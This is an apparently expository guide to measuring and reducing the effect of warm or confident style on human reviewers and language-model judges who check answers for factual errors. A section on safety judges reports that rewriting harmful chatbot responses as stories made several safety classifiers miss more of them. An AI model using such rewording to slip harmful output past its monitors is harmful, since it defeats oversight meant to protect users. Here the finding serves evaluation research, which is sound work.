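More reviewers can't make up for too few claims. If the test has only six, one that happens to read oddly in the warm version could produce the whole effect. *Power Analysis and Effect Size in Mixed Effects Models* (Brysbaert and Stevens, 2018) recommends at least 1,600 observations per condition for reaction-time experiments, for example 40 people responding to 40 items. Yes-or-no flags behave differently from reaction times, but the advice to have plenty of both people and items still applies.

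### What a null result can show

Many teams have far fewer than 87 reviewers. A team of 12 using the rotated design would make 120 judgments of false items in each tone, and would have less than a one-in-five chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 47% to 40.5%. If the team found no difference between tones, the margin of error would still be about 12 percentage points either way for the hit rate and 0.5 for d′. That result would be useful because it would rule out a 15-point fall in the hit rate, but it would not rule out the drop in outcome B.

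The team should therefore decide in advance which effects would be too small to change how it works. Zloteanu and Vuorre call this range the region of practical equivalence. If the whole interval around the estimate lies inside the range, the team can treat tone as harmless for its purposes. If the interval extends beyond the range on one or both sides, the result is inconclusive, even if it is statistically significant. In their example, 106 judges made 40 judgments each, but the estimates were too uncertain to confirm either an effect or its absence.

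Showing that an effect is small takes more data than detecting a moderate one. If tone has no effect, the team needs about 5,800 judgments of false items in each tone for an 80% chance that the interval will lie within 3 points of zero. It needs a quarter as many for the interval to lie within 6 points. A small team can repeat the test every few months with new claims and analyse the results together, or pool them with results from other teams using the same procedure. It should commit to a plan for this before seeing the first result, since stopping as soon as the result looks significant would produce too many false findings.

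### Error prevalence and vigilance

Half of the items in this test are false, while in ordinary work perhaps one in twenty would be. People tend to miss what they're searching for more often when it is rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in 10% of images or fewer.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons between searches where targets were rare and searches where about half the images had one. Rare targets raised the threshold for reporting a target by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The largest shifts came from small studies, so the true average may be lower. The shift was larger when people learned after each image whether they were right, probably because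 the feedback kept confirming that there was nothing to find.

These were visual tasks such as finding a letter or a weapon in an X-ray image, but if reviewers shifted in a similar way, the test would overstate the share of errors they catch at work. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of errors and wrongly flag 20% of true items in the test. If their threshold is half a unit higher on the d′ scale at work, they will catch 51% and wrongly flag 9%, even though their sensitivity is the same. A comparison of sensitivity between tones should therefore apply to ordinary work better than the hit rates do.

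Making errors as rare in the test as they are at work would require reviewers to judge many more answers. At one error in twenty, each reviewer would need to judge 400 answers to see 20 false ones. A reasonable compromise is to use the half-and-half test to compare tones, then plant a few errors in ordinary work over several weeks to estimate the share that reviewers catch there. In both cases, reviewers shouldn't know the proportion of errors or get feedback on each item until the measurement is over.

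Planted errors can also change the behaviour they are meant to measure. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) had people do 250 searches in which a tenth of the displays contained a target. Adding 50 searches with a known target, followed by feedback, helped people find more of the rare targets without increasing false alarms. But the improvement was mostly for targets that looked like the planted ones. If a team plants only wrong dates, its reviewers may get better at checking dates but no better at noticing a wrong dose. The planted errors should therefore vary as much as the real ones and appear equally often in each tone.

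For the same reason, it can be worth continuing to plant errors after the test. Airport security systems insert images of fictitious weapons into X-rays of real luggage and tell screeners when they have found one. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with such a system detected more threats than airports without one. Screeners also found the work more engaging, which may matter because attention drifts when there is little to find. Dewis, Hout and colleagues studied 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026) and concluded that such lapses were the main reason participants missed rare targets. A short test with an error in every second answer gives reviewers little chance to drift, so it could miss an effect of tone that appears only after a long stretch of dull work.

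### Other ways the test can mislead

The test should use the reviewers' normal instructions and screen, because telling them to hunt for errors may hide an effect that tone has on their normal work. A general warning might do little. In the registered report *Unconscious deception detection measured by finger skin temperature and indirect veracity judgments*, people who knew in advance that some speakers would lie were no better at telling liars from truth-tellers. But students who had to press a key at each error in a story later repeated fewer of those errors, so a task that makes people check every sentence probably changes how they read. If the reviewers' job is to edit a draft and approve it, an edit that corrects the key sentence can count as a flag.

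Easy errors also make tone look harmless. If a change in tone lowers a hit rate of 47% to 40.5%, the same effect on reviewers' doubt would lower a hit rate of 98% by less than one point. The team would need thousands of judgments to detect that drop, and could wrongly conclude that tone makes no difference to harder errors.

If rewriting a claim to change its tone also changes its meaning, the rewrite can make tone appear to have an effect in either direction. For example, if the warm version of a false answer is vaguer than the plain one, reviewers may flag it less because it is less wrong. The team can use the model to estimate the effect of tone for each claim, and should reread any claim with an unusual estimate. If the overall effect disappears when the team removes one or two claims, it probably came from how those claims were rewritten.

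### Acting on the result

The size of the effect matters more than its statistical significance. Suppose a team reviews 10,000 answers a month and 5% of them contain an error. If reviewers caught 40.5% of those errors instead of 47%, they would miss about 33 more a month. The team can estimate what those errors would cost and compare that with the cost of preventing them.

If tone has only changed reviewers' threshold for flagging errors, clearer instructions about when to flag may be enough. If it has made them less able to tell errors from correct claims, the team should either rewrite the text in a neutral tone before reviewers judge its accuracy or put the evidence beside each claim.

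The records of time and sources can help the team choose a remedy. If reviewers open fewer sources when an answer is warm, the team could require a source for every claim they approve. If they open just as many but still miss more errors, that rule is unlikely to help. After any change, the team should repeat the test with new claims, because reviewers may remember the old ones.

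## Ways to remove style before judging accuracy

If a test shows that reviewers catch fewer errors when an answer sounds warm or confident, the team can try to keep tone from affecting the reviewers' accuracy judgments. It can ask them to rate accuracy separately, rewrite the answer in neutral prose, or split it into single claims and check each against a source. It can also leave the answer unchanged and adjust the scores statistically afterwards.

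Suppose a chatbot gives a tourist this answer:

> What a wonderful choice for your first trip to Paris! The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899, and it's been stealing hearts ever since. Here's a story you'll love: the writer Guy de Maupassant may have often had lunch there, because it was the one place in Paris where he couldn't see the tower!

Builders completed the tower in 1889, so the date is off by ten years. The lunch story is a popular anecdote that may not be true, so "may" is the right word in the answer.

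### Rating accuracy on its own

The easiest method is to change only the rating form, so that raters read the answer as written but score its accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. They could then give the Eiffel Tower answer a high score for language and a low one for accuracy, whereas a single score would blend the two.

Wu and Aji tried this on their set of answers, which varied in length, errors and quality of English. They defined accuracy as factual correctness and logical consistency, and counted tone as part of language. Crowdworkers rated all three qualities on one form, while GPT-4 judged each in a separate query. The table compares two types of answer using the same chess-style ratings as before.

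| Judge and question | Short, correct | Long, several minor errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, overall quality | 1096 | 1206 |
| GPT-4, accuracy | 1158 | 993 |
| Crowdworkers, overall quality | 970 | 1032 |
| Crowdworkers, accuracy | 963 | 1036 |

When GPT-4 judged overall quality, the long flawed answer would have beaten the short correct one about 65% of the time. When it judged accuracy alone, that fell to 28%. The crowdworkers' preferences hardly changed when they judged accuracy alone. They would still have preferred the long flawed answer 60% of the time, and they rated short answers with major errors (955) almost as accurate as short correct ones (963).

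This is probably because a new rating form doesn't give raters any new facts. GPT-4 probably knew enough to answer these general questions, and asking it about accuracy prompted it to use that knowledge. A crowdworker who doesn't know when the tower opened, and doesn't look it up, can judge only by a general impression. The raters in the study by Hosking and colleagues who marked irrelevant replies as less factual had the same problem. The experts' accuracy ratings were close to their overall ratings, which suggests that they were already prioritizing the facts.

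People can give different answers to separate questions about content and style when they have the information they need. In *Evaluating Style-Personalized Text Generation* (2025), raters compared pairs of texts on content and on style, and agreed with one another more often about content. But the study defined content as how well a text responded to the request, which raters can judge without checking facts.

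Asking people to look only for errors can also produce false alarms. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025, *Real-World Summarization*) asked 124 crowdworkers to mark errors in short, deliberately upbeat hotel summaries and gave them the full hotel descriptions for comparison. Only 24% of the workers passed both attention checks. Experts at the travel company examined 60 of the marked passages and found no error in 32. The researchers suspect that workers who couldn't quickly find a detail in a long description marked it as wrong.

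Rating accuracy separately from style takes little extra effort, so it is worth doing with raters who know the subject. With other raters, it mainly makes it look as though someone has checked the facts.

### Rewriting the answer in neutral prose

A neutral rewrite removes the tone before the reviewer sees the text. A person or a language model takes out praise, emotional words, emojis and friendly asides, but keeps every claim, including the false ones, with its numbers and hedges. Someone else compares the two versions, and the reviewer then judges only the rewrite. The Eiffel Tower answer becomes:

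> The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899. It has been popular ever since. The writer Guy de Maupassant may have often had lunch there because it was the one place in Paris where he could not see the tower.

Even in this short text, the rewriter has to decide whether "stealing hearts ever since" is decoration or a claim that the tower has always been popular. Keeping it as a claim is safer, because a reviewer can mark it as too vague to check but can't check a claim that the rewriter has deleted.

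The wording of the instructions matters when a model does the rewriting. *MANTIS* (2026), a study of fake news detection, instructed a model using a Chinese prompt to remove emotional language, describe the same events and claims neutrally, and keep the certainty of each fact unchanged. The prompt in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) required a version with the same stance, a similar style and length, and no emotional language. That prompt suits a study of persuasion, but it is too loose for checking errors because two texts can take the same stance and state different facts.

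The best evidence that neutral wording helps comes from experiments by Park and colleagues on confident explanations and by Chen and colleagues on emotional arguments. Their results suggest a gain of five to seven percentage points in reported errors at best, and part of that gain may come from reviewers flagging more statements overall, including correct ones. Neither study tested whether reviewers do better after existing warm or confident text is rewritten in neutral wording.

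Rewriting can also change how certain a claim is, because words like "may" affect both tone and meaning. If the rewriter drops "may" from the Maupassant story, the reviewer will judge a claim that the chatbot never made. Steyvers and colleagues also found that hedges help readers find errors when they match the model's own confidence. A rewrite that made every sentence sound equally sure would remove that help.

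Language models often change how certain a statement sounds when they reword it. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, asked five models to paraphrase single sentences. The paraphrases changed the expressed certainty of 38% to 64% of scientific findings and 24% to 38% of sentences from radiology reports. Most models raised certainty more often than they lowered it. A rewrite meant to remove warmth could therefore make an answer sound more confident, which may also lead reviewers to report fewer errors.

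Better instructions helped only partly. When Belem and colleagues told the models to keep the meaning, add nothing and preserve the certainty of the original, the average share of scientific paraphrases with changed certainty fell from 51% to 40%. Increases and decreases in certainty became about equally common, which nearly removed the bias towards confidence. In medical text, one model had raised the certainty of 20% of sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five successive ones, which is a good reason to rewrite from the original each time.

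These percentages depend on another language model's judgments of which text sounded more certain. Its judgments matched the average human opinion more closely than a typical annotator's did, but the annotators agreed only weakly with each other (0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Many of the changes are probably too subtle for most readers to notice. The models were also several months behind the best available now, although larger models in the same families were not consistently better.

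Limiting a model to light edits does not guarantee that it will preserve the text's meaning either. In Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, models told to correct only the grammar of human essays still changed the essays' meaning significantly.

A model that removes style from a text can also introduce new errors or silently correct old ones. For example, while removing exclamation marks from a passage about the Eiffel Tower, it may change a wrong date to the correct one, 1889. The reviewer then approves the corrected version, but the tourist receives the original with the wrong date. Silent corrections are worse than added errors, which the reviewer can at least question.

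### Checking the rewrite

A general question about whether two texts mean the same thing is a weak safeguard. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, made one small change in each of 80 passages, such as "roughly" to "exactly" or "some" to "all". Four language models then judged whether each altered passage kept its original meaning. In one condition, the rest of the passage was untouched. In another, a model had reworded every other sentence, as it would in a neutral rewrite.

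| Judge | Approved with the rest unchanged | Approved after rewording | Approved after rewording, with a checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 34 of 76 | 61 of 77 | 19 of 80 |
| DeepSeek | 12 of 73 | 60 of 77 | 1 of 78 |
| Qwen | 1 of 78 | 27 of 78 | 0 of 78 |
| GLM | 0 of 74 | 18 of 78 | 0 of 77 |

Every approval in the table is a mistake. Rewording the surrounding text made all four judges miss far more changes, even though the altered sentence stayed the same. In one case, DeepSeek identified the change from "often" to "always" but called it minor and approved the passage. The checklist removed nearly all the mistakes for three of the judges. It had the judges check each factual claim, qualification, negation, expression of possibility or frequency, scope and causal statement.

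The checklist may also lead reviewers to reject good rewrites. The only harmless change Kaliutau tested was adding a heading to the original passage, and GLM rejected 8 of 77 such passages when it had the checklist. The study included no faithful full rewrites, so it can't show how often reviewers using the checklist would reject them. A team could find out by including some in its own test. The team could also show the original wording beside each changed hedge or number, as Kaliutau recommends where certainty matters, but it should show this comparison to someone other than the accuracy reviewer.

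### Checking single claims against sources

Splitting an answer into claims removes more of the tone than rewriting does, because it also removes the flow of the paragraph. The steps are to:

1. List each claim as a sentence that makes sense by itself, replacing words such as "it" and "there" with names.
2. Separate claims that could be true or false independently, and keep each hedge with the claim it limits.
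3. Find a reliable source for each claim that doesn't depend on the chatbot's answer.
4. Mark the claim as supported, contradicted or unsettled, and save the passage that decided it.

For the Eiffel Tower answer, the result might look like this:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899. | Contradicted: it was completed in 1889. |
| The Eiffel Tower has been popular since its completion. | Unsettled: "popular" is too vague. |
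| Guy de Maupassant may have often had lunch at the Eiffel Tower. | Supported as a possibility: the story is well known but uncertain. |
| His reason may have been that he could not see the tower from there. | Supported as a possibility, for the same reason. |

The list uses "may" twice because the word applied to both the lunches and the reason for them. Without it, the third and fourth claims would present an anecdote as history, and a careful reviewer would have to mark them as unsettled.

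Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, show how much effort this work takes when people do it thoroughly. They split 170 model answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media into 1,913 claims. Three professional annotators checked every claim against web pages from approved sites. They found support for 49% of the claims and evidence against 13%. The pages didn't settle another 29%, and the rest were opinions or otherwise impossible to check.

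The work cost about $7.50 per claim, or $84 for an average answer with 11 claims. Checking only the claims that directly answered the question would have cut the cost to about $21 per answer. But those claims contained only 70 of the 250 errors, because side remarks were more numerous and just as likely to be wrong. A team that checks only the direct claims needs to be confident that errors in side remarks do less harm.

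Annotators can judge claims consistently once somebody has found the right passage. When two more people judged 50 of the claims with the deciding passage in front of them, all the truth labels agreed in 94% of cases. But the annotators in the main study also read the full answer, so the study doesn't show whether hiding the answer's tone would have improved their judgments.

Claims in some subjects are harder to classify as true or false. In *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?* (2026), pairs of annotators with degrees in the relevant field judged single claims against reference documents. In the arts and humanities, they agreed on 73% of claims, barely more than expected by chance given how often each annotator chose each label.

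Software can reduce the work of checking by labelling claims before a person sees them. When people audited one such tool for *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), they confirmed 97% of its "supported" labels but only 65% of its "unsupported" ones. A reviewer could focus on the claims labelled unsupported, though about a third would be false alarms. But if the tool labels 1,000 claims as supported and 3% of them are wrong, a reviewer who skips those claims would miss 30 errors.

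### What a claim list leaves out

How a text is split into a list of claims affects the verdict on its accuracy. If the list keeps a claim with several parts together, a checker may accept all of it on evidence for one part, which *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports as a recurring error. *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that splitting can also alter a claim, so that the version on the list is true while the original is not. The score also depends on the number of claims. An answer with one error scores 75% if the list has four claims and 90% if it has ten.

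Claims can also go missing when a model extracts them. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) checked a list of 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one misrepresented the original, and three claims were missing from the list. Those answers were about people, science and geography, so they probably contained few claims hidden in warm language, such as "stealing hearts ever since".

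A reviewer who sees only a list of extracted claims, not the original text, cannot tell if a claim is missing. *GANDR* (2026), which tests a tool for checking legal answers, acknowledges this limit in its human evaluation. People who can see the text do notice gaps. In *Fact-Check Your Information (FYI)* (2026), 15 of 22 people began by letting an AI pick out the claims in an article, but few treated its selection as complete. One person added two claims to the four the AI had found.

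Even a complete list of an answer's claims can't show what the answer should have included but didn't. If a chatbot explains how to take a painkiller but leaves out the maximum daily dose, every claim on the list may still be true. Park and colleagues found that omissions are hard to spot even in a full explanation, and that people who missed a flaw agreed with and trusted the AI about as much as people who read flawless explanations. One remedy is for reviewers to write down what a good answer must include before they look at the list.

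Having different people check each claim can also hide contradictions between claims. If a paragraph says that Maupassant had lunch in a tower completed in 1899, a reviewer who knows he died in 1893 could spot the wrong date from the paragraph alone, but not if one person checks the lunch and another checks the completion date.

Finally, an answer can mislead through emphasis even when every sentence is true. A reply about a treatment might spend five warm sentences on patients who recovered and half a sentence on a common, serious side effect. The list removes this imbalance by giving each claim one line. Schmidtová and colleagues had a separate label for true information that was misleading out of context, and their crowdworkers applied it to 19% of the hotel summaries. That figure is unreliable because many of the marked passages contained no error, but the category is useful because checking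 facts one at a time would miss such statements.

### Adjusting scores for style

Statistical control leaves both the text and the rating task unchanged. It has mainly served to rank chatbots on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two answers from unnamed models and vote for the better one. LMSYS, the group that ran the site, described the method in *Does style matter?* (2024). The usual ranking gives each model a strength, β, and predicts votes from the difference between the two strengths. Style control adds the differences in style between the two answers:

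log odds that A wins = (β_A − β_B) + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + …

Each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, such as length, and each γ is the weight that voters give that feature. The chance that A wins is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−L), where L is the log odds. A computer estimates all the strengths and weights together from the votes. For length, z starts as the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by the sum of their lengths. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ by 0.02 on this scale, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. The values are then normalised so that the weights for different features are comparable.

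Suppose model A beats model B in 60% of votes, and its answers are always one normalised unit longer. A 60% win rate is a log odds of 0.41, and LMSYS estimated the weight for length at 0.25. Subtracting that weight leaves 0.16, so A's predicted share of votes would be 54% if the answers were equally long.

In April 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emojis and emotional tone to the style features it controlled for. Another language model sorted the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive. The table gives the weights from both analyses.

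| Feature | Style control, 2024 | With tone added, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.249 | 0.238 |
| Lists | 0.031 | 0.020 |
| Headings | 0.024 | 0.029 |
| Bold text | 0.019 | 0.014 |
| Emojis | n/a | −0.004 |
| Very positive tone | n/a | 0.029 |
| Positive tone | n/a | 0.015 |
| Neutral tone | n/a | −0.026 |
| Negative tone | n/a | −0.043 |
| Very negative tone | n/a | −0.003 |

Length mattered far more than any other style feature. Controlling for length and formatting moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th place and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 6th to 4th. Also controlling for tone and emojis lowered models known for expressive answers, such as Grok-3, and raised the plainer Claude 3.7. Very positive answers beat neutral ones in 64% of direct comparisons, but that figure is not adjusted for length or for which model wrote the answer, so tone may explain only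 a small part of it.

This method takes little work once there are enough votes, and it can't accidentally alter a claim. But the adjusted ranking still estimates which model people would prefer if style were equal, and the adjustment doesn't correct the votes of people who missed an error such as a wrong date. It can also remove some of the substance, because longer answers may be better. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that sets out its reasoning, which may be both longer and more accurate, and acknowledges that voting data can't fully separate style from substance.

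A team could apply the same model to accuracy judgments instead, using answers with known errors. If warm wording makes reviewers more lenient towards true and false claims alike, as in outcome A of the worked example, the team could correct the average number of flags. If reviewers also rate their doubt, the team could set a lower threshold for sending warm answers to a second check. But if warmth makes true and false claims harder to tell apart, as in outcome B, no adjustment can restore the information missing from the ratings. Knowing that reviewers are too lenient on warm answers also doesn't tell the team which answers contain errors. Statistical control is therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether to send a particular answer.

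### Judging a stripped version and the original

Most of the objections to rewriting and claim lists apply when reviewers see only the stripped version. They are much weaker if someone also reads the original, which is the version that users will see. The team could divide the work like this:

1. One reviewer checks the claims against sources without seeing the original.
2. A second reviewer gets the original with the verdicts, and looks for missing claims, contradictions, omissions, misleading emphasis and unjustified certainty.
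3. Someone corrects the original, and the second reviewer confirms that each correction is in it.

For the Eiffel Tower answer, the first reviewer would catch the wrong date. The second would make sure the warm paragraph included the correction, and could ask whether "stealing hearts ever since" misrepresents the tower's history. If one person does both jobs, they should check the claims first, so that the tone can't influence those verdicts.

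The second reviewer still sees the tone, so warm wording might make them miss an omission even if it can no longer make them miss a wrong date. A list of required points, written in advance, would help them catch omissions. The extra reading also costs money, which is easier to justify for medical advice than for restaurant suggestions.

Reviewing the stripped text helps the team estimate how many errors will remain after the check, but not how many of those errors users will notice or believe. To learn that, the team has to test users with the original text. If it tested only the stripped text, it could make a chatbot much more persuasive when wrong without seeing any change in its scores.

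### Comparing style removal with sources, expertise and time

Other kinds of help may improve error detection more than removing tone does. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) had 162 people judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation of whether the answer was right. The table gives the average time for correct judgments, and approximate hit rates, false-alarm rates and d′ calculated from the reported accuracy and acceptance.

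| Help provided | Wrong answers rejected | Right answers rejected | d′ | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 74% | 9% | 2.0 | 46 |
| Three paragraphs | 81% | 16% | 1.9 | 33 |
| AI explanation | 40% | 2% | 1.8 | 25 |

People with the AI explanation missed more than half of the errors. Their sensitivity was only slightly lower, though this estimate is rough because there were so few false alarms. The explanation seems mainly to have made them more willing to accept every answer. Irons and colleagues had instructed the AI to justify each answer, so a more balanced explanation might do less harm. Every group had some help, so the experiment can't show how much a source improves on having none. But the kind of help can change the hit rate by 30 to 40 points, compared with the six or seven points that separated neutral from confident wording in reported errors.

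Reviewers also have to use the source. *Show me the evidence* (2026), a study of fact-checking with AI, displayed the evidence within the task, and people relied on it throughout. It contrasts this with earlier research in which only about 7% of people clicked on sources, even for health questions. A summary of the same study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) adds that people consulted the evidence less when they also had a written explanation, but returned to it when the explanation seemed flawed. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people tended to think statements were more accurate when they came with citations, so citations can mislead reviewers who don't open them.

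Expertise helps, as the experts in Wu and Aji's study showed, but it has limits. For *DeepFact* (2026), Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues recruited PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. The researchers hid test claims with known answers among the others, and four fifths of these test claims were wrong. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Rejecting every one would have scored about 80%, if any form of rejection counted as correct.

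The specialists then reviewed disputes in which an AI had challenged an existing verdict and supplied evidence for its view. After four rounds with increasingly capable AI systems, the verdicts' accuracy had risen to 90.9%. The evidence probably explains much of this gain, but the specialists also had more time and several chances to reconsider. Huang and colleagues note that a single claim in such a report can take hours to verify, so changing the tone would not have made the original task easy.

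More time appears to help mainly when reviewers have something useful to read. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people given the full article took 39% longer than those given three paragraphs but were not significantly more accurate overall. The full article helped more with answers that combined information from several places, where short extracts may leave out something important.

Training may give a smaller benefit. In *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026), a briefing on the tactics of misinformation made people more sceptical of false claims but not of true ones, widening the gap between their ratings of the two by 0.23 points on a seven-point scale. Prompting people to think about accuracy had no clear effect.

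These studies used different tasks and measures, so we can't use them to rank the methods exactly, but a team with an extra minute per answer would probably catch more errors by putting a relevant passage beside each claim than by making the prose neutral. Removing the compliments from the Eiffel Tower answer wouldn't help a reviewer who doesn't know the date see that "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899" is wrong, but one sentence from a reliable history of the tower would. Neutral wording is most likely to be worth the time when reviewers already have good sources and a test shows that tone still makes them miss errors.

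## Whether automated judges are less affected by style

A team could also have an automated judge, a language model that grades another model's output, check accuracy. It doesn't get bored after grading a thousand answers, and a compliment at the start of an answer shouldn't affect its mood. But it learned from human writing, and often from human ratings, so it may also have learned to associate good style with good content. Tests show that style changes these judges' verdicts, though not always in the direction one would expect from people. It is less clear that style makes them miss factual errors, because in many tests the judges chose which answer was better overall.

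### Early evidence

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) had models compare chatbots' answers overall and on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. Across chatbots, the overall score correlated almost perfectly with the style score (r = 0.999) and less closely with the correctness score (r = 0.88). But the same model gave all the scores, so its overall judgment may have influenced its style scores rather than the reverse.

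The researchers then changed an important fact in every answer from one chatbot. In other versions, they had GPT-4o-mini change the style of the answers and told it to keep every factual claim. The factual errors lowered the chatbot's overall score by 13%, while a sarcastic tone lowered it by 96%. A score of 50 would fall to about 44 with the errors and to 2 with the sarcasm.

An assistant that is always sarcastic is worse, so some penalty was fair. The judge may also have noticed the errors but given them little weight, and an overall score can't distinguish that from missing them. The experiment is a good reason not to use overall scores to check accuracy. Asking a judge about accuracy alone may still work. In Wu and Aji's study, it made GPT-4 much less tolerant of long, flawed answers.

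### Storytelling and missed harm

Safety judges classify a chatbot's responses as harmful or safe, so researchers can count their misses and false alarms. For *Know Thy Judge* (2025), Eiras, Zemour and colleagues took 50 harmful and 50 safe responses and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, formal news or stories. A person who labelled the rewritten responses without seeing the judges' original labels agreed with the earlier human labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows four judges' results on the originals and the stories, with d′ calculated from the published rates.

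| Judge | Harmful responses missed | Safe responses flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 12% → 36% | 22% → 14% | 1.9 → 1.4 |
| ShieldGemma | 50% → 70% | 10% → 4% | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| WildGuard | 2% → 12% | 12% → 6% | 3.2 → 2.7 |
| LLaMA Guard | 4% → 2% | 12% → 18% | 2.9 → 3.0 |

Three of the judges became more lenient towards both harmful and safe stories. For ShieldGemma, a higher threshold explains nearly all of the extra misses. Sensitivity also seems to have fallen for HarmBench and WildGuard, but with only 50 responses of each kind, a drop of half a unit could be due to chance. LLaMA Guard became slightly stricter, so judges built for the same job don't all respond to a story in the same way.

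### Confident and emotional wording

Newer and larger models are harder to sway with style. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, tested 18 judges on pairs of answers that people had already compared. They added a stylistic feature to the worse answer, removed it from the better one, and counted how many of each judge's correct verdicts became wrong. The table gives the results for four judges. Prometheus is a model trained specifically to grade answers.

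| Judge | Assertive wording | Emotional wording | Agreement or flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.9% | 5.5% | 8.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 11.6% | 6.7% | 9.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.3% | 22.3% | 39.7% |
| Prometheus-7B | 68.4% | 51.4% | 45.4% |

These percentages overstate the harm because they leave out verdicts that changed from wrong to right. Across all 12 biases in the study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost 384 correct verdicts and gained 291, a net loss of about 2 percentage points in accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo lost 1,087 and gained 118, a net loss of about 22 points.

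Confident wording seems to have little effect on automated judges that know the facts. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) used questions about common misconceptions and rewrote the wrong answers to sound certain and the right ones to sound hesitant. Claude Opus 4.6 still chose the right answer 99% of the time, and two smaller open models did so 92% and 93% of the time. People did worse in the experiment by Park and colleagues, where they reported fewer errors in confident explanations. But the models had an easier task, because they chose between a right and a wrong answer, while people had to find flaws in a single explanation. The models may also have seen the answers in training, since the questions have been public for years.

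Emotional wording still biases recent models. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) used 150 maths and science questions, each with two correct answers, one clearer than the other. They compared judges' verdicts before and after one of the answers was rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. The judges included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and eight typed decision models, which are cheaper and return a probability for each option without writing an explanation. When the clearer answer was made emotional, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%. Emotional tone also biased the ordinary language models, and those from 2026 were no less biased than those from 2024.

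The decision models marked emotional answers down, much as people doubted emotional headlines in the experiments by Phillips and colleagues. Both answers in each pair were correct, so there were no errors to miss. If the models also marked emotional answers down in an accuracy check, the wording would cause false alarms rather than missed errors. Lukassen and colleagues acknowledge that the emotional rewrites may have been less clear, which would be a fair reason to prefer the other answer.

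### Ease of reading for a model

Low perplexity, which means that a language model can easily predict a text, is a rough counterpart to human processing fluency. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked in *Fairness or Fluency?* whether perplexity explains why judges favour answers in English. They gave seven judges questions, each with a right and a wrong answer, one in English and the other in one of 14 other languages. When the question was in English, most judges leaned towards the English answer whether or not it was right.

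Perplexity explained only part of this. For one judge, its correlation with preference was between −0.3 and −0.4, and English answers kept an advantage over equally predictable Chinese ones. The study compared languages, not tones, so it doesn't show that smooth English prose makes a model miss errors. It suggests that predictability alone doesn't explain a judge's preferences, just as ease of reading doesn't fully explain people's.

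### Telling the judge to ignore style

The obvious remedy is to tell the judge to ignore style. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) told two older open models to grade students' answers to maths, programming and essay questions only on content, and not to penalise grammar, style or informal language. Each answer had a standard version and versions with grammatical errors, informal language or non-native phrasing.

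Llama 3.3 still scored informal essays an average of 1.90 points lower on a 10-point scale, and Qwen 2.5 scored them 1.20 points lower. Style made little difference to the scores for maths and programming answers, probably because a model can check an equation or a piece of code directly. With an essay, it has to judge the quality of the argument, which slang may make less clear. The researchers conclude that the instruction failed, but they had no comparison without it, so it may have halved the penalty or done nothing.

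Yin and colleagues compared judges with and without a warning that named the bias. The warning raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on emotionally worded answers from 86% to 91%, but made almost no difference to gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. When wrong answers came with invented citations, the warning helped all three judges, raising Claude's accuracy from 79% to 91%. Warning Claude in advance also worked better than having it review its verdicts afterwards. Of the 106 mistakes it initially made on answers with citations, the warning corrected 62 and the review corrected 28.

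The citation results are hard to interpret because only the wrong answers had citations, so a judge could have scored 100% by always choosing the answer without them. The warning may have helped Claude ignore the citations, or it may have given Claude a new bias against them. To tell these apart, the test would also need right answers with citations. The test of confident wording has the same flaw, since every confident answer was wrong.

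Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Style Wins, Substance Loses*, avoided this by changing style and substance separately. They took 600 research ideas from published papers and had a model write 15 versions of each. Some versions changed only the presentation, for example by making the idea sound overconfident or visionary. Others removed substance, introduced logical flaws or added useful detail. The table shows averages for four general-purpose judges.

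| Method | Score change from style alone | Stronger idea scored higher | Plain strong idea beat hyped weak one |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 0.57 | 50% | 55% |
| Prompt to consider style | 0.58 | 55% | 57% |
| Style notes from a general model | 1.00 | n/a | 85% |
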